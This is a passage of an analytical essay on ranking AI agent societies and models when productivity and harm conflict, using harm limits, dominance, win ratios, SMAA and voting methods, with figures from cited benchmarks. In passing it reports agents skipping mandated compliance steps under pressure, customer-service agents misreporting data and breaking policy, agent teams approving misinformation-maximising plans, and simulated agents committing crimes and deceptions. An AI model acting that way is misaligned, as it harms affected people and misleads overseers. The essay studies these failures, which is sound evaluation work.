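Rehm (2026) sets the harm limit at zero in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, a study of self-government. It uses a version of the GovSim fishery in which five agents fish for up to 12 rounds and each needs seven units a round. An agent that catches less draws on its savings, and once those run out it leaves the game for good. In some runs the agents can also make laws by writing them as short computer programs, testing them in a sandbox and voting on them. Laws that pass run automatically.

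A run succeeds only if it lasts all 12 rounds and nobody starves, regardless of the size of the catch. When fish were plentiful, self-government raised the success rate from 52.5% to 75.0%, with 40 runs in each condition. The increase is promising, but it was not statistically significant after correction for six comparisons (p = 0.211).

The results for individual models, playing without laws when fish were plentiful, show how much the ranking depends on the harm limit. Each row covers only five runs, so the numbers are more useful for illustrating the rules than for rating the models. Efficiency is the total catch as a share of what the lake could sustainably provide.

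| Model | Runs with no starvation | Runs with anyone left at the end | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 100% | 100% | 70.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 60% | 92.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 60% | 100% | 87.7% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0% | 100% | 58.8% |

Sonnet has the highest efficiency, but GPT-5.4 Mini ranks first if any starvation disqualifies a run. GPT-5.4 Mini's 70% efficiency is what five agents achieve when each takes exactly the seven units it needs, for a total of 35 out of a sustainable 50. None of Mistral Large's runs ended in extinction, but every one had at least one starvation, so they would all pass a limit based on extinction and all fail one that allows no starvation.

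Rehm doesn't count exile as a failure, which matters most in the harshest version of the game, where the lake shrinks until it can't feed five agents. Self-governing groups succeeded there in only 2.5% of runs. Success rose to 27.5%, or 11 of 40 runs, when the agents could reason at length, and also when they instead started with a treasury of 100 units. All 11 successes with longer reasoning involved exiling members, while ten of the 11 with the treasury kept all five agents. If exile also disqualified a run, longer reasoning would have no successes and the treasury would have ten.

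A limit also can't distinguish between societies if they all break it. Without laws, all eight models had a success rate of zero in the harshest game, although Qwen 3.5 Flash ended with 2.8 survivors on average and five models always ended with none. A ranker needs a second rule for societies that fail, such as ordering them by how far they exceeded the limit.

### Successes that broke the rules

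Companies care about procedure as well as survival. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MAC-Bench, a compliance benchmark with 847 rules from privacy laws, the EU's AI Act and security standards. Its 4,128 scenarios give agents a job, such as producing a salary report, and pressure them to cut corners, for example with an urgent order from a simulated chief executive. An auditor then checks the full log of the agents' actions to catch skipped steps, such as encryption, that ordinary tests miss. Zhao and colleagues call this failure of ordinary tests "omission blindness".

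The combined score multiplies the success rate by the compliance rate. Under strong pressure, GPT-5 had the highest success rate, 98.2%, but its compliance rate was 35.2%, so it scored 34.6%. Claude 3 scored highest, at 47.6%, with 91.4% success and 52.1% compliance. Both models are now old, but another of the benchmark's comparisons is directly relevant to agent societies. It used GPT-4o throughout and changed how the agents were organised. The last column applies the same multiplication.

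| Organisation | Success | Compliance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy (AutoGen) | 96.8% | 38.5% | 37.3% |
| Fixed roles and procedures (MetaGPT) | 91.8% | 65.7% | 60.3% |
| Debate (ChatDev) | 89.1% | 70.3% | 62.6% |
| One agent alone (ReAct) | 88.5% | 72.1% | 63.8% |

Accounting for compliance exactly reverses the order. Zhao and colleagues suggest that each agent in a hierarchy concentrates on its own subtask and none considers the whole policy.

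Multiplying by the compliance rate, however, discounts output for harm without setting a limit on harm. The rate is the average share of rules that agents followed, with more weight on serious ones, so GPT-5's 34.6% doesn't show how many of its runs were clean, meaning that they broke no rules. The share of clean runs could be zero, if every run followed about 35% of the rules, or about 35%, if some runs followed all the rules and the rest followed none. Claude 3's rate doesn't show its share of clean runs either, so a ranking that credited only clean successes could put either model ahead.

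Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) apply such a rule in *Beyond Task Completion*. They reexamined three models working as customer service agents for an airline and a retailer, and accepted a success only if it passed six checks, including whether the agent obeyed company policy and reported data truthfully. Between 27% and 78% of the recorded successes failed at least one check. The share of tasks that a model completed on all four attempts fell from 18–58% to 2–24%, and the ranking of the models changed. The exact figures are less certain than the size of the drop, because the judge was GPT-5, one of the three models under test, and some tasks had contradictory scoring.

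Rules of this kind must also define a violation. *AutoOntologyBench* (2026), which reports "valid" successes alongside ordinary ones, counts a forbidden action only if it took effect. If the system blocks the action, the agent's success still counts as valid. This suits an operator who cares about damage, but it doesn't distinguish an agent that never attempts a forbidden action from one that is repeatedly blocked.

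### Safety Gym and its successors

Researchers who train simulated robots have used harm limits for much longer. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced Safety Gym, in which robots reach goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding hazards and fragile objects. Safety Gym measures unsafe contact separately from the task reward. The paper ranks every agent that breaks the harm limit below every agent that keeps it. Among agents that keep the limit, one ranks above another only if it dominates the other on reward and the rate of harm during training.

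The results from Ray and colleagues show how severe this is. An algorithm called CPO earned 78% as much reward as one that ignored safety, but it failed because it exceeded the harm limit by 59% as much. Two others cut the excess to about 2%, but earned only 24% and 33% of the reward. Ray and colleagues would allow that excess as "within noise of zero". The rule can't rank these two against each other, because the one that earned more reward also did slightly more harm during training.

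Ray and colleagues give two reasons for preferring a limit to a penalty. First, designers can't tell before training how large a penalty will make a robot safe enough. This matters less to a ranker, who already has the results. The second reason also applies to ranking. Safety often has a saturation point, beyond which reducing harm further makes no meaningful difference, but a weighted sum would keep rewarding the reductions.

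This approach is now routine. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), the successor to Safety Gym, marks the algorithms that break the limit and highlights the highest reward among the rest. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats two rival algorithms as failures for breaking the limit, although they earn higher returns than its own algorithm.

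A limit on average harm can be met even when many individual cases exceed it. In one test, *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) found that half of the sampled situations were over the safety limit even though the average was within it. Similarly, a limit of one theft per run on average allows nine runs with no thefts and one with ten. A ranker should therefore state whether a limit applies to the average or to every run.

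### Comparing pairs, with death first

Medical researchers have a version of strict priority that works with many runs instead of one average. Trials of heart treatments often count the first bad event that each patient has, which treats a hospital stay like a death and ignores a death that follows one. The *win ratio*, which dates from 2012, puts death first. Pocock, Gregson and colleagues (2024), in *The win ratio in cardiology trials*, explain the steps:

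1. Pair every patient who got the new treatment with every patient who didn't.
2. In each pair, the patient who lived longer wins.
3. If neither died while researchers were following both, the patient who stayed out of hospital longer wins. Further outcomes can come after that.
4. If the two are still level, the pair is a tie.
5. Divide the new treatment's wins by its losses.

In PARTNER, a trial of a new way to replace heart valves, pairing each of the 179 patients in one group with each of the 179 in the other gave 32,041 pairs. The win ratio was 1.87, and about 12% of pairs were ties.

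The same method can compare societies of agents. Pairing each of the ten Gemini agents with each of the ten Mixed agents makes 100 pairs. Gemini wins 70 of them on survival because seven Mixed agents died. Even if the three Mixed survivors won all 30 of their pairs on posts, Gemini's win ratio would be 70 ÷ 30, or 2.3. If each society had several runs, a ranker would pair whole runs instead of individual agents, because agents in the same world affect one another.

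The win ratio gives death strict priority within each pair, but in the total it counts a win on the least important outcome as much as a win on survival. *Fallacies of Using the Win Ratio in Cardiovascular Trials* (Ajufo, Nayak and Mehra, 2023) lists this equal weighting among the method's faults, along with ignoring ties. Suppose societies A and B are each run ten times, and every run of A is compared with every run of B. A loses all its agents in one run but produces more than B ever does in the other nine, and nobody ever dies in B. A wins 90 of the 100 pairs and loses 10, so its win ratio is 9.

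A milder form of this happened in TRILUMINATE, a trial of a heart valve repair that had a win ratio of 1.48. The repair won 0.8 percentage points more pairs than it lost on death or valve surgery. It lost 3.0 points more than it won on hospital stays, and won 14.4 points more than it lost on patients' ratings of their own health. The patients knew which treatment they had received, which could have biased those ratings. Pocock and colleagues recommend publishing the differences at each level, and anyone ranking agent societies should do the same.

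The gridworld results show why averages aren't enough to calculate a win ratio. The LLM-generated rules led to nine attacks or thefts over ten runs, while HHH led to none, and survival was the same in every run. If all nine happened in one run, HHH wins only ten of the 100 pairs of runs on conflict. The other 90 tie on conflict, so the more productive society can win them. If the nine were spread over nine runs, HHH wins 90 pairs on conflict.

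Someone also has to choose the order of the outcomes, preferably before seeing the results. For *Win ratio analysis for the 1-year composite endpoint*, ten physicians chose the order using the Delphi method, a structured way of reaching agreement, before the one-year outcomes were analyzed. In another heart trial, ATTRibute-CM, the investigators changed their choice twice while the trial was running.

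### When a hair's breadth decides

A limit on harm can let a tiny difference, or a counting error, change which society ranks first. Suppose a ranker excludes any of the five worlds with more than 300 crimes, then ranks the rest by posts. The announcement's count of 352 crimes would exclude the Mixed world, leaving Claude first. If the ranker used the paper's count of 237 instead, Mixed would qualify and rank first with 360 posts.

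One reply is to take the limit from a source outside the ranking. Ling and colleagues base their limits on documented regulations, such as minimum wages and caps on risky investments. A minimum wage is just as sharp a cutoff, but the person ranking the societies didn't choose it to favour one of them.

Another option is a tolerance band. The ranker could pass societies with fewer than 200 crimes, fail those with more than 400, and either call the rest undecided or reduce their scores gradually across the band. Mixed would then be a borderline case on either count. Some versions of ELECTRE soften the veto similarly, by making an objection grow stronger between two thresholds.

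In pairwise comparisons, the band is the margin a difference must reach to count. EMPULSE, a trial of a heart failure drug, required a gap of five points on a symptom questionnaire. The margin mattered because 69.5% of pairs were still tied when the comparison reached the questionnaire. The researchers also tried margins of 2, 10 and 15 points and no margin, and the strength of the evidence hardly changed.

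But combining a margin with strict priority can make the ranking circular. Suppose the ranker ignores differences of one theft. Society A has no thefts and completes 30% of its work, B has one theft and completes 50%, and C has two and completes 70%. B beats A on output and C beats B on output, but A beats C on thefts. Sorting societies into fixed classes, such as 0 to 1 thefts and 2 to 3, gives a consistent order of B, A, C, but it creates another sharp cutoff, between one theft and two.

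### Trivial harms and tiny risks

Strict priority can also let a trivial harm outweigh any amount of output. A gridworld theft moves only one unit of material, but if the ranker compares conflict first, a single theft would put a society that finished both projects below a peaceful one that built nothing. The problem is worse when the ranker measures harm finely, because exact ties are then rare. No two of the five worlds had the same number of crimes, so if the ranker compares crimes first, posts never affect the ranking.

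The objection is strong when all harms come first, but much weaker when only grave ones do. A ranker can give strict priority to preventing deaths, particularly where they represent human deaths, and include petty theft in a weighted sum with output. Alternatively, a harm limit can allow a few minor incidents.

Risk makes the problem harder because every society has some chance of disaster, and the chances are almost never exactly equal. If avoiding disaster has strict priority, a society with a one-in-a-million risk ranks above one with a two-in-a-million risk, no matter how much more the second produces.

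The usual answer is to limit the probability instead of trying to minimise it. Ray and colleagues describe such limits, known as chance constraints, which have the form

P(total harm ≥ C) ≤ d

For example, a ranker might accept at most a 1% chance (d) that six or more of ten agents die (C) in a 15-day run, then rank the societies that meet this limit by output. A handful of runs is too few to show that a society meets the limit. The limit also treats losing six agents the same as losing all ten. To account for severity, the ranker can also limit the average harm in the worst few percent of runs.

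Limiting the risk from each society can still leave an operator who runs many of them with a high overall risk. If 100 societies each have a 1% chance of disaster and fail independently, the chance of at least one disaster is 63%. Keeping the risk for the whole group at 1% would require a limit of about 0.01% for each society.

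## Ranking without weights, or with only partly known ones

A ranker has to choose a level for a harm limit, or weights for an index. For some pairs of societies neither choice matters, because one society is ahead whatever the ranker values. For others, partial information about the weights is enough, such as knowing that survival matters more than posts. How many pairs a ranker can settle in these ways depends on how often the outcomes conflict.

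### Dominance on the five worlds

Dominance can rank two societies, A and B, without weights. Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2012) prove in *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices* that A scores at least as high as B under every possible set of weights exactly when A is at least as good on every outcome. If A is at least as good on every outcome, no weighted sum can put it behind B. If B is better on even one outcome, B scores higher when all the weight is on that outcome.

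Dominance also makes the choice of scale irrelevant. 249 posts are still more than 18 whether the ranker uses min-max scores, logarithms or ranks. The choice of goalposts changed the order of Claude and Mixed in an index, but it can't affect a comparison based on dominance.

The five worlds of *Emergence World* form ten pairs. This is how they compare on survivors, crimes and posts:

| Pair | First world is better on | Second world is better on |
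|---|---|---|
| Claude – Grok | All three | None |
| Claude – GPT-5-mini | All three | None |
| Claude – Gemini | Crimes | Posts |
| Claude – Mixed | Survivors, crimes | Posts |
| Gemini – Mixed | Survivors | Crimes, posts |
| Gemini – Grok | Survivors, posts | Crimes |
| Gemini – GPT-5-mini | Survivors, posts | Crimes |
| Mixed – Grok | Survivors, posts | Crimes |
| Mixed – GPT-5-mini | Survivors, posts | Crimes |
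| Grok – GPT-5-mini | Posts | Crimes |

Dominance orders only the first two pairs. Mathematicians draw a partial ranking like this as a Hasse diagram, which has a point for each society and a line from each one down to those directly below it. Here Claude is at the top, with one line down to Grok and another to GPT-5-mini. Gemini and Mixed have no lines because dominance doesn't rank either one against any other society.

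Even two verdicts help someone who has to choose one world. If only survivors, crimes and posts matter, that person can rule out Grok and GPT-5-mini, because Claude is better than either on all three. The choice is then between Claude, Gemini and Mixed.

Counting crimes per agent-day instead of in total also puts Gemini narrowly above Grok. Gemini had 4.55 crimes per agent-day and Grok had 4.58, assuming the ten Grok agents lived for exactly four days each, or 40 agent-days in total. If they lived for more than 40.2 agent-days, Grok's rate falls below Gemini's and the two can again no longer be ranked without weights.

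Mixed probably moves above Grok too, and the evidence for this is stronger. It had 2.9 crimes per agent-day over roughly 122 agent-days. It would lose its advantage over Grok's estimated rate only if the true number of agent-days were below 77.

Adding verified deceptions to the original three outcomes removes both original verdicts, because the Claude world has the most. The Hasse diagram becomes five unconnected points.

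A society cannot be dominated if it does better than every other society on at least one indicator. Akkil and colleagues describe the GPT-5-mini world as at or near the floor on every indicator, but it is the only world with no deceptions, so no other world can dominate it if the ranking includes deception.

### Why more outcomes mean fewer verdicts

If the ranker counts only posts, it can order all ten pairs, because no two worlds produced the same number. Adding survivors leaves eight pairs ordered, then adding crimes leaves two, and adding deceptions leaves none. Each added outcome can remove a pair's order, because the lower-ranked society may do better on it. It can create an order only between two societies that tied on every earlier outcome.

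Suppose the outcomes were unrelated, so that leading on one said nothing about the others. The chance that one of two societies leads on all k outcomes would then be

2 × (1/2)^k

The chance of dominance is then a quarter for three outcomes, an eighth for four, and about one in a thousand for eleven, the number of Agent World Indicators. A scorecard that long will almost never show dominance unless its indicators tend to rise and fall together.

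In human development, countries where people live long also tend to have more schooling and higher incomes. Foster and colleagues tested the old, additive HDI on 177 countries and found that 69.7% of pairs kept the same order under all weights, far more than the quarter that unrelated components would give. Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2013), in *Composite Indices*, link the share of robust comparisons to Kendall's tau, which measures how often two outcomes put a pair in the same order rather than in opposite orders.

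The agreement is much weaker among the top ten countries, where only four of the 45 pairs had the same order under all weights. These countries are closer in overall level, so one is more likely to be ahead of another on some of health, schooling and income but behind on the rest. Anyone choosing between a few strong agent societies will probably face the same difficulty.

In the five worlds, crime conflicts most with the other outcomes. Except for Claude, the societies that survived and wrote a lot also had more time and more agents to commit crimes. Leaving crime out would restore eight pairwise rankings based on survivors and posts, but one of them would put Gemini above Claude, which would not help a reader who cares about Gemini's 683 crimes.

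### When only the order of importance is known

Many people who can't say how much weight survival deserves would still agree that it deserves at least as much as crimes, and that crimes deserve at least as much as posts. This ordering rules out most weightings, including any that put more than a third of the weight on posts.

A scores at least as high as B under every remaining weighting exactly when none of A's running totals is lower than B's corresponding total. The running totals add up each society's scores in order of importance: the survivor score alone, then the survivor and crime scores together, then all three.

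The reason is that any weighted sum can be rewritten in terms of the running totals. If w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the weights on survivors, crimes and posts, and T₁, T₂ and T₃ are the running totals, then

Index = (w₁ − w₂) × T₁ + (w₂ − w₃) × T₂ + w₃ × T₃

When the weights are in descending order, none of the three multipliers is negative, so a society whose running totals are all at least as high as another's can't have a lower index. All three totals must be at least as high to guarantee this, because each one alone decides the result under some allowed weighting. T₁ decides it when survivors have all the weight, T₂ when survivors and crimes have half each, and T₃ when all three outcomes have a third each. Foster and colleagues prove more generally that checking such corner cases is enough for any set of weights defined by linear constraints.

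With min-max scores, where no crimes scores 1 and 683 crimes scores 0, the running totals are:

| World | Survivors | Survivors + crimes | Survivors + crimes + posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 1.000 | 2.000 | 2.681 |
| Gemini | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.773 |
| Mixed | 0.300 | 0.785 | 1.785 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.000 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| Grok | 0.000 | 0.732 | 0.749 |

Eight of the ten pairs now have an order. Claude ranks above every other world and Grok ranks below every other, which accounts for seven of them. Gemini also ranks above GPT-5-mini, though its second total is only 0.003 higher.

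The order of Mixed and GPT-5-mini remains undetermined because Mixed has the higher first and third totals but GPT-5-mini has the higher second total. Splitting the weight evenly between survivors and crimes and ignoring posts gives GPT-5-mini 0.50 and Mixed 0.39. Mixed had three survivors to GPT-5-mini's none, but 350 more crimes. Giving posts a third of the weight puts Mixed ahead.

Either Gemini or Mixed could still rank higher, but Mixed leads only in the last total, 1.785 to 1.773, so it wins only when the three weights are almost exactly equal. If crimes and posts share the remaining weight equally, Gemini wins once survival's weight exceeds 0.337. Mixed wins in about one in 5,000 of the allowed weightings. That share rises to about 6% if the ranker uses the paper's count of 237 crimes for Mixed instead of 352.

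This test also depends on the scale, because it adds scores from different columns. With scales of 0 to 1,000 for crimes and 0 to 500 for posts, Gemini's last total is 1.88 and Mixed's is 1.67. Gemini then ranks above Mixed under every allowed weighting, and only the order of Mixed and GPT-5-mini remains undecided.

The scale also determines what "at least as much" means. With min-max scores, saying that survival matters at least as much as crimes means that going from no survivors to ten is worth at least as much as going from 683 crimes to none. One agent's survival must then be worth at least as much as preventing 68 crimes, and preventing a crime must be worth at least half a post. Someone who considers 50 arsons as bad as one agent's death would reject the 68-crime minimum, even if they agree that "survival matters more than crime".

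An order of importance also helps with the four-outcome comparison, where dominance ranked none of the pairs. If survival comes first, followed by crimes, deceptions and posts, seven of the ten pairs can be ranked, and Claude is above all the others. Its lead over GPT-5-mini is very small, however. Their totals over the first three outcomes are 2.000 and 1.997, and the difference comes from GPT-5-mini's two crimes. If deceptions come before crimes, Gemini ranks above Claude under some of the allowed weightings.

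People may also agree on a range for each weight without agreeing on the order of the weights. Seth and McGillivray based a test on that assumption and used it to check whether countries' HDI improvements over time were robust. Suppose survivors, crimes and posts must each get between 20% and 50% of the weight. The corner cases are then the six ways of assigning 50%, 30% and 20% to the three outcomes. Claude is first and Grok is last in all six. Eight pairs again have a definite order, but they are not the same eight, because Mixed now always ranks above GPT-5-mini and Gemini no longer always does. If crimes get 50% and survivors 20%, GPT-5-mini's near-perfect crime score outweighs Gemini's ten survivors and 281 posts.

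### Counting the weightings that favour each world

When it is unclear which of two societies should rank higher, a ranker can ask how many weightings favour each one. This is the idea behind stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis (SMAA), which Lahdelma, Hokkanen and Salminen (1998) designed for groups of decision makers who can't or won't state their preferences. The analyst works out which weights would make each option the best, instead of asking the group for weights.

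In practice, a computer draws thousands of random weightings. For three outcomes, it can pick two random numbers between 0 and 1 and cut a stick of length 1 at those points. The lengths of the three pieces are the weights, and all weightings are equally likely. If the outcomes' order of importance is known, the longest piece goes to the most important outcome and the shortest to the least important. The computer then ranks the societies under each weighting and counts the results.

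Geometry also gives the exact shares for three outcomes and five worlds. The next table lists them for min-max scores on survivors, crimes and posts.

| World | Possible ranks | Share of weightings that put it first | Average weights when first (survivors, crimes, posts) | Possible ranks if survival ≥ crimes ≥ posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 1–3 | 83.8% | 0.356, 0.379, 0.265 | 1 |
| Mixed | 1–5 | 11.5% | 0.098, 0.131, 0.771 | 2–4 |
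| Gemini | 1–5 | 4.7% | 0.502, 0.021, 0.477 | 2–3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2–5 | 0% | – | 3–4 |
| Grok | 3–5 | 0% | – | 5 |

The second column shows each world's *rank interval*, the best and worst ranks it can get under any weighting. Mixed can come first if posts have nearly all the weight, and last if, for example, survivors have a weight of 0.43 and crimes 0.57. Grok can't do better than third. To rank higher, it would have to beat GPT-5-mini, which it does only when crimes have very little weight, and then Gemini and Mixed both rank above it.

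The third column is SMAA's acceptability index. The fourth gives the central weights, which are the weights typical of someone who would choose that world, and these are often the most useful result. A supporter of Gemini would typically put about half the weight on survivors, half on posts and only 2% on crimes. Few operators would share those priorities, and those who do can see what trade-off they are accepting. SMAA also has a confidence factor for uncertain measurements, such as Mixed's crime count.

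Counting only first places can miss a good compromise. Lahdelma and Salminen therefore extended the method in *SMAA-2* (2001) to count how often each option gets each rank. Given the order of importance, for example, Gemini never comes first but comes second under more than 99.9% of weightings. If the Claude world were unavailable, Gemini would be the obvious replacement for anyone who accepts that order.

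### How far the weights can move

A ranker who already has a preferred set of weights may want to know how wrong they can be before a verdict changes. Foster and colleagues measure this with

r = A ÷ (A + B)

where A is the leader's margin at the chosen weights, and B is the largest margin by which it could lose under any other weights. If no weights make it lose, B is 0 and r is 100%. A value of 30% means that the leader stays ahead if the ranker keeps 70% of the chosen weighting and replaces the other 30% with any weighting at all.

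Starting from equal weights on survivors, crimes and posts, the three closest comparisons near the top come out as follows:

| Verdict at equal weights | A | B | r | Order is safe if every outcome has at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude above Gemini | 0.303 | 0.092 | 77% | 8% of the weight |
| Claude above Mixed | 0.299 | 0.319 | 48% | 17% of the weight |
| Mixed above Gemini | 0.004 | 0.700 | 0.6% | 33.1% of the weight |

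Claude leads Gemini and Mixed by almost the same margin, but its lead over Gemini is much harder to reverse by changing the weights. Gemini can gain at most its small advantage over Claude in posts, while Mixed has a large advantage. Mixed's lead over Gemini is not a meaningful finding, because almost any change to the weights could reverse it.

The HDI has the same pattern, though its published table doesn't show it. In the 2004 data, Australia led Sweden and Ireland led Canada by 0.006 each. Australia's lead had an r of 100% because it was ahead on health, education and income. Ireland's had an r of only 14% because it was well behind Canada on health. Iceland's lead over the United States was twice as large, at 0.012, but its r was 28% because Americans had higher incomes. Norway ranked first, but its lead over Iceland had an r of only 19.5%.

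The measure also works for a geometric mean if the ranker first replaces each score with its logarithm. Scores of zero need the same care as before, because zero has no logarithm.

Comparing two societies under the same weights each time avoids mistakes that can arise when each society is given the weights that make it look worst. With no limits on the weights, the worst-case method ranks each society by its lowest score: 0.68 for Claude, 0.30 for Mixed and 0 for the other three. This looks cautious and leaves few gaps in the ranking, but it compares Claude's score on posts with Mixed's score on survivors. It can also miss dominance. Foster and colleagues give the example of two options that score 2, 3, 3 and 2, 4, 4. The second matches the first on one score and beats it on the other two, but the two options tie under the worst-case method because both have a lowest score of 2.

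### The objection to counting weightings

The obvious objection to the 84% figure is that treating all weightings as equally likely is itself a weighting. Random weights on three outcomes average a third each, so the method in effect brings back equal weights. If most real operators care mainly about output, their weights fall mostly where Mixed wins, and we can infer little about their rankings from Claude's 84%.

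The share also depends on how the ranker divides up the outcomes. Adding deceptions as a fourth column, with min-max scores and all weightings equally likely, produces this:

| World | First with three outcomes | First with four outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 84% | 40% |
| Gemini | 5% | 31% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0% | 20% |
| Mixed | 12% | 9% |
| Grok | 0% | 0% |

A world in which every agent died now comes first under a fifth of all weightings. Adding the honesty column gave honesty a quarter of the total weight on average, though nobody chose that figure. Splitting crimes into thefts, punches and arsons would shift the shares in another direction.

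Assumptions about the weights can change how Gemini and Mixed rank. If all weightings of the three outcomes are equally likely, Mixed beats Gemini only 55% of the time. Among weightings that put survival first and posts last, Gemini wins more than 99.9% of the time.

Lahdelma and colleagues describe an acceptability index as a measure of the variety of valuations that support an option. It isn't meant as the probability that a society is best. On that reading, 84% means that people with many different priorities could agree on Claude, not that 84% of people do. If the ranker knows something about people's preferences, the method can use it by drawing weights only from the range those people accept.

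This reply is convincing for only some of the results. The zeros for Grok and GPT-5-mini with three outcomes hold however likely each weighting is, because no weighting puts either world first. Rank intervals and the 17% threshold for Claude don't depend on these likelihoods either. The 84% figure and the average weights do, though readers can at least compare the average weights with their own values. "Claude comes first for anyone who gives survivors, crimes and posts at least 17% each" is therefore a better headline than "Claude comes first in 84% of cases", because readers can check whether it applies to them.

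### How often real trade-offs arise

If productive societies were usually also the safest, dominance would settle most comparisons and weights would hardly matter. Some recent experiments measured both productivity and harm, and their results depend heavily on what the researchers compared.

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared one agent with a team of agents running on the same model. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, set 12 tasks. In ten, a simulated consultancy advised a client on a problem such as raising a bank's profits. Each was based on a case in which a US federal agency had taken action against a company. In the other two, a software team built a news recommender or a system for deciding which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis.

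Each task had a business score and an ethics score, both from 0 to 1. For the consultancy, language models graded the proposals, judging ethics by principles from Anthropic's published constitution for Claude. For the software, the business scores measured article views and cost per patient, and the ethics scores were based on the share of misinformation recommended and the share of sepsis cases missed. The table shows the team's average score minus the single agent's.

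| Setting | Opus 4.1: business | Opus 4.1: ethics | Opus 4.5: business | Opus 4.5: ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.550 | −0.483 | +0.062 | −0.045 |
| News recommender | +0.087 | −0.142 | +0.098 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.163 | −0.154 | +0.013 | −0.007 |

In all three settings, the team did better at business and worse on ethics than the single agent, so neither dominates. With Opus 4.1, the single agent ranks first in the consultancy if ethics has more than 53% of the weight. The threshold is 51% for sepsis and 38% for the news recommender. Equal weights would therefore rank the team first for the consultancy and sepsis, and the single agent first for the news recommender.

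The transcripts suggest why teams behaved worse. Managers split the work into narrow pieces, and the agents doing them tended not to consider the ethics of the whole. Agents who did raise concerns by email got no answer, and their colleagues then stopped writing to them. In one run of the news task, an agent that had written a more balanced algorithm still approved a colleague's plan that maximised misinformation.

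Single agents refused more often than teams, and a refusal gets a perfect ethics score, but refusals explain only about 22% of the ethics gap in the consultancy tasks. Human raters who didn't know which proposals came from teams also found the teams' proposals less ethical, giving them an average score of 0.38, compared with 0.72 for single agents' proposals.

These results don't show that teams usually face such a trade-off. The researchers chose tasks in which business and ethics conflict, and in the news task they gave misinformation higher expected views. With Opus 4.5, the gap nearly closed in two of the three settings, and the GPT models showed no consistent gap. Teams of GPT-5-mini agents did worse at business than a single agent, partly because they couldn't format their emails correctly.

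Dominance was still useful within the study. Among 90 randomly sampled consultancies, those with a hierarchy or a central hub did slightly worse on both business and ethics, so a designer can avoid those structures without deciding how much ethics is worth. But replacing agents told to ignore ethics with ordinary ones raised the ethics score and lowered the business score, so judging that change requires weights.

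Training can produce a trade-off in a single agent too. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, trained four small open-weight models for safety, for helpfulness, for one and then the other, and for both at once, using pairs of transcripts in which one was better than the other. Plaut tested the models on ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks that involve simulated tools. In one task, the agent is asked to change a patient's medication but isn't given the new dose. A language model scored safety and helpfulness separately, each from 0 to 3.

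Whatever the order of training, models that became safer became less helpful by a roughly proportional amount. A straight line explained 77% of the variation, and no recipe clearly improved both scores. Training for both at once produced another point on the same line. The order did affect where a model ended up. On average, models kept 84% of their safety gain after later helpfulness training, but almost none of their helpfulness gain after later safety training.

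If every version of a model lies on such a line, no version dominates another and the ranking depends entirely on the weights. But safety and helpfulness don't have to trade off this way. In the transcripts used for training, the two scores were almost unrelated (R² = 0.01), and an agent that gathered information before acting could get full marks on both. Plaut tested only one training method on one benchmark, and had far fewer examples for training on both goals at once.

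Dominance seems to settle far more comparisons between different models. Plaut also scored 28 configurations of existing models without further training. With Qwen 3 32B as the judge, GPT-5.1 scored 2.60 for helpfulness and 2.51 for safety. It dominated 19 of the other 27 configurations, including GPT-5.2 and every Llama model in the table. Of the remaining eight, seven were more helpful but much less safe, and one, GPT-5, was slightly safer but less helpful.

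Changing the software around a model can also improve both outcomes. In *MoMHa*, Mukherjee and Tanjim (2026) had a coding agent rewrite the program that builds a model's prompts, routes its calls and reads its answers. When the agent searched for accuracy, safety and low token use together, the resulting programs averaged 0.539 on accuracy and 0.781 on safety, compared with 0.478 and 0.569 for an earlier method that searched for accuracy alone. The safety score gave equal credit for refusing unsafe requests and for helping with harmless ones, so a program couldn't get a high score by refusing everything.

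The same experiment shows that a very small lead on one measure is enough to prevent dominance. A rival method called DSPy used more than three times as many tokens and had a safety score of at most 0.747, but it is not dominated because its accuracy, 0.542, was 0.003 higher. Even if token use were ignored, a ranker would have to put about 92% of the weight on accuracy before DSPy came out ahead.

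## Letting each outcome vote on the order

A ranker who finds dominance too strict can put one society above another if it does better on most outcomes, not necessarily all. The ranker orders the societies from best to worst on each outcome, treats each order as a ballot, and combines the ballots with a voting rule. This method uses only the order within each column, so the ranker doesn't need to put the outcomes on a common scale or decide how many posts offset one crime.

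### Three ways to count the votes

*Pairwise majority* compares the societies two at a time and puts A above B if A is better on more outcomes than B. With survivors, crimes and posts as the voters, Claude, Mixed and Gemini each beat both of the extinct worlds in *Emergence World*. The results among the three are:

- Claude beats Mixed 2–1, on survivors and crimes.
- Mixed beats Gemini 2–1, on crimes and posts.
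- Claude and Gemini tie 1–1. Both have ten survivors, Claude had fewer crimes and Gemini had more posts.

No ranking matches all three results, because putting Claude above Mixed and Mixed above Gemini also puts Claude above Gemini, but Claude and Gemini tie.

If nine Claude agents had survived instead of ten, the comparisons would form a full cycle, with Gemini beating Claude, Claude beating Mixed, and Mixed beating Gemini. Whichever world the ranker put first, another would beat it. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in 1785.

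The *Borda count*, named after Jean-Charles de Borda, always gives a ranking. With five worlds, the best world on each outcome gets 4 points, the next gets 3, and so on down to 0. Tied worlds share the points for their places.

| World | Survivors | Crimes | Posts | Total | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 3.5 | 4 | 2 | 9.5 | 79% |
| Mixed | 2 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 58% |
| Gemini | 3.5 | 0 | 3 | 6.5 | 54% |
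| Grok | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 3.5 | 29% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.5 | 3 | 0 | 3.5 | 29% |

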